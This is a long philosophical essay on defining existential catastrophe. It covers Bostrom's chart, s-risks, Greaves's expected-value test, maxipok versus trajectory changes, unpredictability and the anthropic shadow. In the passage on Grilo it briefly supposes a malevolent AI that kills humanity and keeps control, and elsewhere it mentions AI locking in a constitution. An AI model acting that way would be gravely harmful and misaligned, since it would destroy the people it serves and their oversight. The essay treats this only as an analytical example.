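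The broad sense of "humanity" doesn't help here, because it includes the killers. Bostrom could instead appeal to "flawed realisation", a category from his 2013 paper in which a civilisation reaches technological maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have. The outcome would then be an existential catastrophe if the new beings were not conscious, or if fanaticism made their lives much less valuable. But Torres can stipulate that their lives are excellent.

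Bostrom would then have to accept that the killing of 8 billion people was not an existential catastrophe. This is uncomfortable but consistent, because "existential" describes what happens to the long-term future, and a crime can be about as bad as any in history without ruining that future. The killing would still be a global catastrophe.

Torres preferred to change the definition so that the victims of an existential catastrophe must be either the present population or a future population that we care about. This gives the intuitive answer in both stories, because we would welcome the wiser species but not our murderers. But it makes the category depend on who "we" are, since the religious extremist might care very much about the copies.

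Torres later gave up looking for a single best definition. Torres's *Existential Risks: A Philosophical Analysis* (*Inquiry*, 2019) compares five definitions and tentatively concludes that the choice should depend on context. For the public, Torres recommends "human extinction or civilizational collapse". For establishing the subject as an academic field, Torres suggests that a definition based on a significant loss of expected value may work best. Neither definition uses the three axes from 2015.

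### Worse than extinction

Both later versions of Bostrom's chart have two further labels in brackets, "cosmic" at the top of the scope axis and "hellish" at the far end of severity. Bostrom explains them in a footnote to the 2013 paper. After a cosmic disaster, no part of the universe that we could ever affect would be able to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. A hellish outcome, such as a horrible incurable disease, is much worse than death or not existing. He does not explore either possibility there.

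Bostrom's 2002 paper has an example that would count as cosmic, although he didn't yet use the word. Some physicists had speculated that a particle accelerator might tip empty space into a state of lower energy. A bubble of this lower-energy space would then spread at the speed of light through the galaxy and beyond, tearing all matter apart. Bostrom thought this seemed impossible on the best theories of the time. If it did happen, it would destroy the prospects of any alien civilisations in its path as well as ours.

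Writers on s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, examined the part of the chart that Bostrom had left unexplored. In *S-risks*, a talk on behalf of the Foundational Research Institute, Daniel (2017) introduced them as the risks with the greatest possible scope and severity. Daniel gave hens in battery cages as an example of lives that are worse than not existing. An s-risk would be roughly as severe as factory farming but affect vastly more beings, and would involve far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Most of Daniel's examples involve artificial minds that can suffer, perhaps without their creators realising this.

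Daniel uses "cosmic" a little differently from Bostrom. In Bostrom's footnote, a cosmic disaster prevents minds from arising across a large part of the universe. In an s-risk, the minds exist and suffer. *Risks of astronomical suffering*, an entry on the website LessWrong, similarly contrasts most existential risks, which are frightening because they would prevent good experiences, with s-risks, which are frightening because they would cause bad ones.

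Hellish outcomes also change how much severity matters. If 10¹⁶ people could have had good lives, extinction loses all of that value but adds no future suffering. If the same number of people instead have lives as bad as those lives would have been good, the loss is twice as great, and if their lives are worse still, the loss has no obvious limit. So scope over time outweighs severity only if we assume that nothing is much worse than death.

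Even so, Daniel warns against arguing that we should work on s-risks first because they are the worst risks. Scope and severity don't measure how likely a risk is, whether anyone can reduce it, or how many people are already trying to.

Some s-risks may be existential risks by Bostrom's chart but not by his sentence about potential. The chart's existential area includes everything with at least pan-generational scope and at least crushing severity, which seems to cover every s-risk. The LessWrong entry concludes from the sentence about potential that every s-risk is existential, but Daniel describes a possible exception, a future in which a quarter of the universe is full of suffering and the rest is full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity achieving its full potential. It would then not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's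 sentence, even though the suffering would put it in the worst corner of his chart.

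## Is the real test how much of the future is lost?

The best test that philosophers have proposed is how much of the future's expected value an event destroys. It explains why a permanent tyranny belongs in the same category as the death of everyone, which Bostrom's chart couldn't explain without the idea of lost potential. The test's main weakness is that it needs a cut-off for how large a loss must be to count as existential, and any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary if possible futures differ in value only by degrees.

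Greaves considers defining existential risk by extinction, by the value an event actually destroys, by the expected value it destroys, and by lost potential. She finds problems with the first two definitions and so turns to expected value. She thinks that lost potential, properly understood, is the same as lost expected value.

### Extinction as a benchmark

Greaves's best version of the extinction definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She added "sentient" to Bostrom's wording, so intelligent machines that felt nothing would not count as survivors. But she says in a footnote that such machines might go on to create large numbers of happy beings, in which case their takeover need not be a catastrophe. So survival matters mostly as a means to a good future.

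The definition is also too narrow, since it leaves out collapse without recovery and permanent tyranny. Greaves therefore uses extinction as a benchmark, defining an existential catastrophe as any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

This benchmark works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves assumes it would be, notes that some moral theories imply otherwise, and leaves open what benchmark supporters of those theories should use.

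In a 2024 post about her paper, Vasco Grilo doubts the benchmark for a different reason, arguing that another intelligent species would probably replace us. Grilo assumes that this would take 132 million years on average, twice the time since the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that no such species appears in time is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. Grilo makes an exception for a malevolent AI, which would stay in control after killing us and prevent another species from taking our place.

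The arithmetic is right, but the 132 million years comes from a single case, our own. We could not have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence never evolved, so its evolution here tells us little about how often it evolves. Still, Grilo's argument shows that how bad extinction is depends on what would happen afterwards. If Grilo is right, an asteroid that killed everyone would delay the future more than destroy it.

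### The value an event destroys in fact

The simplest way to measure the damage is by how much value is eventually lost. On this definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by comparing the world as it will be with a world in which humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. Anything that is the same in both worlds, such as the pleasures of distant aliens, makes no difference.

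Suppose you help a stranger across the road. The delay slightly changes when other people meet, and so which children they conceive. A century later, someone who would otherwise never have been born sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Helping the stranger caused the loss of most of the future's value, so by this definition it was an existential catastrophe.

Greaves finds this a little strange but not obviously wrong. It doesn't imply that we should stop helping strangers, because refusing to help could also lead to a disaster, and nobody can tell whether helping or refusing is more likely to cause one.

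Counting only the harm within the event itself would avoid the strange result. This rule would count the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami, but not the dictatorship that followed the walk across the road. It would also exclude almost every existential catastrophe, because most of the loss from extinction or tyranny comes in the centuries afterwards.

Another solution is to count only losses that follow from the event in a reasonably predictable way. This excludes the road-crossing but still counts the tyranny. It also moves away from the idea that existential risks are the unpredictable ones. The event itself need not be predictable, but given that it happens, the evidence must suggest a much worse future. Greaves thinks it is then more natural to define the catastrophe directly by expected value.

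### The expected-value test

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed this in 2015. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves specifies that this means the expected value of humanity's future, and writes the test as a formula. In slightly simpler notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

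E(now) is the expected value of the world on present evidence, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly dies out. The left side is the expected value lost if C happens, and the square bracket is the value of humanity's whole future. α is the fraction of that value an event must destroy to qualify. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

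Her main example is a world dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch. A totalitarian regime takes over and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. To see how the formula works, suppose the future is worth 100 now and would be worth 0 if humanity died out. If the regime lasts, the future is worth 2, and if people overthrow it, the future is worth 100 again. After the takeover, the expected value is

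0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98

The takeover has destroyed 97.02 of the original 100, so it is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. The best possible future is still worth 100, but it has become very unlikely.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that this case is a problem for a definition that requires the loss to be permanent. If we don't call the takeover an existential catastrophe, we exclude the kind of event we want to prevent. If we do, and people later escape, then the loss wasn't permanent. On the wait-and-see definition, people living under the regime can say only that the takeover is *probably* an existential catastrophe. With the expected-value test, we can say definitely on the day of the takeover whether it is one.

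The choice of α matters more when escape is more likely. With the same numbers, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at the 90% threshold only if the chance of escape is below about 8%, while at the 50% threshold it counts if the chance is below about 49%. Two people using different thresholds could therefore agree on every fact about a regime with a 20% chance of collapse and still disagree about whether its arrival was an existential catastrophe.

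The test also excludes small but endless harms without a separate measure of severity. The disease that takes a day from every future life, for example, destroys only a tiny fraction of the future's value.

If we expect the future to be worse than no future at all, the right side of the formula becomes negative, and an event that changed nothing would pass the test. Greaves therefore has to assume that extinction would be bad.

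The other problem is that very unlikely futures can dominate the expected value. By Bostrom's estimates, a future in which people settle other planets could contain vastly more life than one spent on Earth. If value grows in proportion to the amount of life, even a 1% chance of the larger future accounts for almost all of the expected value. An event that ended that chance would then be an existential catastrophe, even if people lived happily on Earth for another billion years.

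### Which probabilities?

An expected value depends on which probabilities are used. Greaves prefers those that the evidence supports, whether or not anyone has worked them out. A person's actual beliefs would be a poor guide, because a bad day can make someone despair about humanity without making the future any worse.

The formula uses the evidence we have now to estimate what the future would be worth if the event happened. It doesn't measure a fall in people's expectations after the event, because extinction would leave nobody with any expectations. There are two ways to make this estimate, and they give different answers in a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in".

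In this case, a dictatorship has taken over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it. Only the regime's inner circle knows that its AI technology has made the regime permanent. Everyone else finds out later. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and discovering that it was permanent was just bad news.

Suppose that before the discovery, the evidence suggested a 10% chance that the regime was permanent. If a permanent regime leaves a future worth 2 and a temporary one leaves a future worth 100, the expected value was 90.2. Learning that the regime is permanent reduces it to 2. If we update on the discovery as we would on any other evidence, the discovery destroys nearly 98% of the expected value and counts as an existential catastrophe.

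Greaves avoids this by asking what the discovery would cause. Finding out that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent. So when we imagine the discovery, we should leave the chance of a permanent regime at 10%, which keeps the expected value at 90.2. This means imagining some situations in which the regime is temporary but people have found misleading evidence that it's permanent. Philosophers call this procedure counterfactual imaging, and some use it in decision theory to avoid counting in an action's favor good outcomes that it indicates but doesn't cause.

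Greaves doubts that counting the discovery itself as a catastrophe would lead anyone to spend money badly, but she would rather be able to say that it is only evidence of one. Her solution seems right, because otherwise publishing a sufficiently alarming report would count as an existential catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind instead. On that approach, the regime's real chance of falling was close to zero from the start, whatever the resistance believed, so the loss happened at the takeover. But it is hard to say what an objective chance is. If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, whatever happens always had a probability of 1. The relevant chances must come from a less detailed description of the world, such as the one we use when we say a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. President Kennedy spoke this way about the Cuban Missile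 Crisis when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves sees no obvious way to choose the right level of description, so she prefers to rely on evidence.

Relying on evidence also has an odd result. If a permanent dictatorship had taken over in 2010 and everyone knew it, the evidence in 2023 would already include the takeover. Supposing that it happened would not change expectations about the future, so in 2023 the takeover would not seem to be an existential catastrophe. The natural reply is to judge an event by the evidence available just before it occurred.

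Near misses are a more serious problem. Commenters on a LessWrong post about Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper discussed a past event that could have wiped out humanity but didn't. One doubted, given how the world looks now, that the event had destroyed most of our expected value. Another replied that expected value depends on what was likely at the time, not on how things turned out.

The reply is correct, but it implies that some events most people would call narrow escapes are existential catastrophes. If an event had a 60% chance of killing everyone, it destroyed 60% of the future's expected value when it began. Under the 50% threshold, it was an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. A large enough existential risk is therefore itself an existential catastrophe, which blurs the distinction that Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw between the two at the start of their paper.

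### What "potential" means

Bostrom's definition covers both premature extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of potential. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't need to mention extinction separately because it would also destroy that potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) explains losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These futures might contain no people, no civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form.

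These definitions are easier to understand than Greaves's formula, but she argues they are less clear than they look. She considers three meanings of "potential".

It might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. This would exclude the dictatorship with an escape hatch, because a wonderful future remains possible after the takeover. Taken literally, it might exclude every catastrophe, even extinction, because there is an extremely small chance that random quantum events would later put humanity back together atom by atom. One could ignore possibilities that remote, but that already means weighing futures by their probability.

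Potential might instead mean how well we could expect things to go if humanity always acted for the best. On this reading too, a permanent dictatorship destroys very little potential, because if everyone acted for the best, the dictator would resign and the future would be as good as before. But we fear such a dictatorship because we don't expect people to act that way.

That leaves expected value, which Greaves thinks is what "potential" should mean, so she would define existential catastrophe directly in terms of expected value. *Democratising Risk*, a paper critical of the field, also describes the two kinds of definition as very similar, though it objects to both.

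They aren't quite equivalent, however, because Bostrom uses "potential" to mean what humanity could have achieved, rather than what we could reasonably have hoped for just before the event. Suppose it is already 99% certain that technology will stop advancing for good, leaving a future worth 10 instead of 100. The expected value is then 10.9. When progress does stop, the expected value falls to 10, a loss of about 8%. By Greaves's test this is not an existential catastrophe, because so little expected value is lost. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe however likely it was beforehand.

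### Enormous losses that end quickly

Bostrom requires the loss of potential to be permanent, but a pure expected-value test counts any sufficiently large loss, however brief. Greaves illustrates the difference with a deliberately unrealistic case called "Short-lived astronomical suffering". This century, a powerful sadist creates more people than we would expect to live after 2200, and all of them suffer constant torture. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 life is back to normal.

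If there are enough victims, their suffering reduces expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves thinks we might still want to exclude this case, because the dangers people actually worry about would make the whole future worse. Her preferred definition therefore requires a *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value.

This seems to bring back the problem of the escape hatch, but Greaves describes a sense of permanence that avoids it. In this sense, a loss is permanent if the event reduces the expected value of the future from every later date onwards. The sadist's crime doesn't do this, because the future from 2200 onwards is as good as it would have been anyway. The dictatorship does, because on the day of the takeover people should expect the future from any later date to be much worse than they had expected before, even though there is a small chance of recovery.

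Adding the condition is still a choice about what to focus on. By stipulation, the sadist's crime is as bad as extinction, and someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering would have no reason to exclude the crime. Greaves says such conditions make a definition more informative but less simple and less widely applicable.

### Existential hope

Expected value can also rise suddenly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases it an "existential eucatastrophe", and they call the chance of such an event an "existential hope". J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe", using the Greek prefix for "good", to describe the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

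Escaping the dictatorship would be an existential eucatastrophe, since it would raise the expected value from 2.98 back to 100. We can then say without contradiction that the takeover was an existential catastrophe and that an equally large piece of good luck later reversed it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if the chance of escape disappeared instead, it would be a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value would be lost. Whether that is true depends on how bad the regime is. If life under it is worth nothing, losing the last 1% chance of escape reduces the expected value from 1 to 0. If the regime leaves a future worth 2, the expected value falls from 2.98 to 2, a loss of about a third, which is below both of Greaves's thresholds. Either way, the loss is tiny compared with the original 100, but the test measures the fraction lost of what is left, so a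 small loss can count as existential in a world that has already lost nearly everything.

The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, and the evolution of multicellular organisms and of intelligence may have been too. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a possible example, and suggests that settling space, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI might be future ones.

Existential hope and existential risk often come from the same uncertainty. If the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 10, its expected value is 55. Learning that we will get the better future raises that value by 45, and learning that we will get the worse one lowers it by 45, so the first event could be a eucatastrophe and the second a catastrophe. Making the better future more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

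The symmetry disappears when one result is nearly certain. If the better future has a probability of 99%, reaching it adds less than 1 to an expected value of 99.1, while missing it subtracts about 89. We also tend to think of catastrophes as events. Building the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, but never building one would not. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make a similar point about a planet where life might have arisen but didn't. It is more natural to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

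### The rule of the "OK outcome"

Greaves doesn't mind that α is vague, because the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. That is a fair defence of a definition, but the vagueness matters more when people use the category to decide what to do.

Bostrom recommends a rule he calls "maxipok". When acting for the good of humanity as a whole, we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, because the future could be so large that almost nothing else would matter as much. But the rule treats all OK outcomes alike. If the threshold α is 50%, an event that destroys 51% of the future's value is a disaster to prevent above all else, while one that destroys 49% still leaves an OK outcome.

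Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that the size of the future gives us reason to care about any lasting change in how history unfolds. Beckstead calls these "trajectory changes". Preventing extinction would be an extreme example. Writing the US Constitution was also a trajectory change, since the document could easily have been different and is now hard to alter. A change that makes the future only slightly better could still be the best thing to work on if it is much easier to achieve.

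Bostrom replied by email that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, such as becoming permanently stuck in a radically worse state. He agreed that the concept is most useful if likely futures fall into "very good ones and very bad ones", and less useful if their value varies continuously. But he thought that extinction does divide futures fairly sharply, and that many good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible path. He also warned that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, but that this eventually reduces it to "do what is best", which is no help.

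Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill later had a similar exchange about Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. In Ord's framework, the value of the future is its average value over time multiplied by how long it lasts. MacAskill thought duration might well be all or nothing, since humanity will probably either die out within a thousand years or survive for billions. But the average value could be anywhere between the best and worst possible. Considering only "drastic" changes therefore makes sense for duration, but not for average value.

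MacAskill imagined a society permanently controlled by people with a mistaken moral theory. Ord answered that this might be an existential catastrophe, and that a counterexample would need to be smaller or only partly locked in. Ord's reply keeps the larger cases within the category, but MacAskill's objection was about the smaller ones.

### The case against maxipok

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives the fullest version of the objection. Its central example is a choice about whether to form a strong world government. Without one, there is a 1% chance that terrorists will use biological weapons to kill everyone this century. The government would eliminate that risk, but it would also permanently entrench some authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable.

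If the future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99, and accepting it gives 95. Following maxipok would still mean accepting it, because a 5% loss is not an existential catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi divide an action's effect into its existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if we avoid catastrophe. Here the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5, for a total of −4, but only the +1 counts under Maxipok.

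That would be harmless if, whatever we did, every likely future were either nearly worthless or close to some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy" and examine three arguments for it.

Bostrom suggests that good civilisations converge on the best path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. People with nearly unlimited wealth might run out of selfish uses for it and turn to moral ones, but their morality could be mistaken. They might, for example, spend it all on temples to a favourite god.

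Another argument is that value has a ceiling, and that any flourishing society comes close to it. This has some intuitive appeal, since if a hundred billion people were living free and wonderfully happy lives in a healthy environment, few of us would accept a 99.9% chance of extinction in exchange for a 0.1% chance of something even better. But MacAskill and Assadi think value has no corresponding floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Terrible futures would then vary enormously in how bad they are, and making one less terrible could matter a great deal.

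The last argument is that the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that all other futures are nearly worthless. Some evidence about human experience supports this. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said that the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light and sound that cause them, which suggests that experiences vary less in intensity. MacAskill and Assadi don't think anyone knows enough to decide.

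They also reply, more generally, that different groups might control different parts of space. If half of all resources went to the best possible use and the rest were wasted, the future would be worth about half of what it could be. A small change in who controls what would then make a small, lasting difference to the future's value. This is their best argument, because it works even if the best use of resources is far better than the second best.

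MacAskill and Assadi reject another possible defence of maxipok, that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. They think a lock-in, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. For example, advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could make exact copies of itself and check them for changes. And if only extinction had lasting effects, we would have reason to prevent extinction, but not the wider class of existential catastrophes that maxipok covers.

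They recommend working on "grand challenges", whose outcomes could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Like Greaves, they set a threshold on expected value, but theirs is much lower and covers gains as well as losses. In *Better Futures*, his 2025 essay series, MacAskill had already described improving the future as a complement to preventing near-term catastrophes.

### Replies

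Much of the disagreement is about how strictly to take Bostrom's rule. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb "at best" and denied that it was absolutely valid. One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a rule of thumb can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might realistically follow. One failure doesn't show that another rule would give better advice, and the reader thought MacAskill and Assadi had not shown that people would do better by following their suggestions.

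The same reader defended a weaker version of Dichotomy. Most lock-ins that take us away from the best futures might leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes even with α at 90%. There would be exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between good and useless projects, but the two-way division could still guide many decisions. This depends on what real lock-ins would be like, and neither side has much evidence about that yet.

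Another reader questioned the argument about dividing up space. If there were very many independent groups, their successes and failures would average out, so most futures in which humanity survived would have a similar total value. Surviving until the division would then matter most, as maxipok implies. MacAskill and Assadi's argument works better if there are only a few groups, or if something we do now would influence many of them in the same direction.

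These replies make maxipok more plausible as a rough guide, but it still gives the wrong answer in the case of the world government, where we know the numbers. The case is less of a problem for the definition than for the rule, because the mistake is to keep using the category after we have measured the loss. Expected value is the right measure here, and by that measure a 5% loss is worse than a 1% chance of extinction, even though only extinction is an existential catastrophe.

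There may still be a practical reason to keep a high threshold. As another reader pointed out, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent.

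## Does unpredictability belong in the definition?

Unpredictability does not belong in the definition, because a predictable event could end humanity and most surprises pose no such threat. Many existential risks are very hard to predict, and this affects how people should deal with them. Including unpredictability in the definition can seem right partly because "unpredictable" has at least four meanings, and an argument that works for one can seem to work for all of them.

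### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

An event can be very improbable even when its probability is known exactly. Anyone who runs a lottery knows the chance that a given ticket will win, even if it is one in many millions. People sometimes call an event unpredictable when they only mean that it is improbable.

People may be able to predict an event even when its lack of precedent makes it seem unpredictable. The Sun is getting brighter and will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes. Astronomers can forecast this even though no human has lived through anything similar.

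In other cases, people can describe the event but can't give it a reliable probability, which is called deep uncertainty. Published estimates of the chance that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, would destroy the Earth ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad from advanced AI, depending on how the question was worded.

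Finally, there are dangers that nobody has thought of. Scientists in 1930 could not have listed nuclear war among the threats to humanity, because nobody discovered fission until 1938.

Bostrom argues that people learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and volcanic eruptions by trial and error because these happened many times. In a footnote to the 2002 paper, he writes that "for most of the serious existential risks, there is no precedent". He makes exceptions for extinction itself, since about 99% of all species that ever lived have died out, and for meteor impacts, since small meteors have hit the Earth often enough to help us estimate the chance of a large one.

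Bostrom's catch-all entry, "something unforeseen", covers dangers that nobody has imagined. He gives a reason for it when he discusses particle accelerators. Physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so an accelerator could cause a disaster that nobody has described, even if all the ones people have described are impossible.

In 2013, Bostrom dealt with deep uncertainty by defining probability as, roughly, how strongly an ideally reasonable observer would expect an event on the evidence available now. In this sense, a cave that might contain a hungry lion is a risk as long as you can't tell whether it is safe, and the first atomic bomb test was a risk for the same reason. He accepts that most existential risk over the next century may come from speculative scenarios with no precise probability, but adds that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible.

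So Bostrom accounted for all four kinds of unpredictability without including any in his definition. Uncertainty affects a risk's probability, which affects how seriously we should take it. This approach works only if people allow for enough uncertainty when they estimate the probability, which is hardest to do when the estimate is very small.

### When the analysis might be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, we should usually not adopt that figure as our own. The figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might contain a mistake.

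Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose that the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and that if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The overall chance is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

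or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

To see why, imagine a billion reports of this kind, each about a different danger. About 999 million of them are sound, and the dangers they cover cause one catastrophe in total. The other million are flawed, and the dangers they cover cause a thousand catastrophes. Almost all of the risk therefore comes from dangers whose reports are flawed, although such reports are rare.

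A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it.

Even when the arithmetic is right, an estimate can be wrong because the model or theory behind it is flawed. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that was incomplete, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from within.

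The Brookhaven collider is a good test of the argument because its safety case contained a flaw. An influential analysis had put the chance of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found that part of the reasoning had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected the error and still concluded that the risk was tiny.

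For a moderate risk, a flaw in the report could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than the report says. But one in a billion is so close to zero that almost any other figure would be higher. One objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out.

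They also apply the argument to themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take the report's figure at face value. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

The weakest part of the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this chance is for a collider. Most mistakes in a safety report would not mean the danger is real. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall chance would be only about two in a billion. The calculation shows that we can't ignore the possibility of a flaw, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

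In practice, some scientists quote far smaller figures. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. No single human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence. Several independent arguments can justify more confidence than one, and Ord and colleagues praise Mangano's analysis for having three, each protecting against the failure of the one before.

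An improbable danger can therefore become unpredictable when the evidence for its low probability is weak, as when that evidence is a single calculation about an untested machine. The lottery doesn't have this problem, because people have held thousands of draws and understand the mechanism.

### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Historical records might also mislead us about existential risks in particular. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that would have prevented anyone from being here to study them. The "shadow" is the set of histories we could not have observed.

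Suppose a hundred planets with life each have an even chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and that life has a one in ten chance of surviving one. About fifty planets have an eruption, and life survives on about five of them, which leaves about fifty-five planets with life. If scientists on those planets study their rocks, they will find signs of an eruption on only about five, or 9%, though the true chance was 50%. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) calls the ratio of the true chance to the apparent one the "anthropic overconfidence parameter". It is 5.5 in this example, and it grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero.

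A disaster that would certainly kill everyone could never show up in our historical record, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates of such events based on history. Tegmark and Bostrom make a similar argument about the whole planet in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* They propose avoiding the bias by using the ages of habitable planets, instead of the Earth's own record of survival, to put an upper limit on the rate of such disasters.

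Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Thomas accepts that if we take our survival as given, the true rate is probably higher than the rate in the record, but argues that our survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and that the two effects cancel out.

The mathematics is short. Let P be the chance of an eruption in each generation, and Q the chance that life survives one. The probability of a history with k eruptions in n generations, all of them survived, is

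[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The last factor, Qᵏ, is the same whatever P is, so it doesn't affect the estimate of P. The rest is the formula for the probability of getting k heads in n tosses of a coin. Someone who sees 9 eruptions in 100 generations should therefore estimate P at about 9%, just as someone who sees 9 heads in 100 tosses should conclude that the coin is heavily biased towards tails.

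People with a hundred generations behind them should find a 9% chance of an eruption per generation much more plausible than a 50% chance. The example of the planets seems to suggest otherwise, because survivors there see a rate of 9% when the true rate is 50%. But if life survives only one eruption in ten, its probability of lasting a hundred generations is about 10⁻²⁶ at the 50% rate and about 2 in 10,000 at the 9% rate.

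The disagreement is about whether our survival counts as evidence. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that if there are enough Earth-like planets, we should expect to find ourselves on one where life survived, even if life dies out early on most of them. Thomas replies that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could easily have had different evidence. Someone who catches only large fish with a wide-meshed net learns little about small fish. But if they know that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide mesh is evidence that there are no small fish.

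Thomas's argument seems right for the record of a single planet. Someone who thinks the universe is large enough to contain survivors however often disasters happen may still not accept it, because then the existence of some survivors is no evidence about the rate of disasters.

The anthropic shadow is the closest thing to a logical link between existential risk and unpredictability. Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, so human extinction will always be without precedent for humans. But we can still predict some causes of extinction, such as the brightening Sun. This reasoning also doesn't apply to every existential catastrophe, because a permanent tyranny or a collapse without recovery would leave people alive to record it.

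### Dangers nobody has thought of

Unimagined dangers could be a large part of existential risk. Michael Dickens points out in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (2020) that the most recently discovered risks tend to look the most dangerous. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have threatened us throughout history, and experts now think they are unlikely to kill us soon. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases became possible in the last century and seem more dangerous. If the trend continues, future technologies may create even worse risks that we can't yet name.

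Some unknown dangers may already exist. Countries had nuclear weapons from 1945, but scientists did not think of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out sunlight, until the early 1980s. Dickens also found two published estimates for unknown risks. In one, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, at least ten times the chance they gave any other danger they estimated, except possibly AI.

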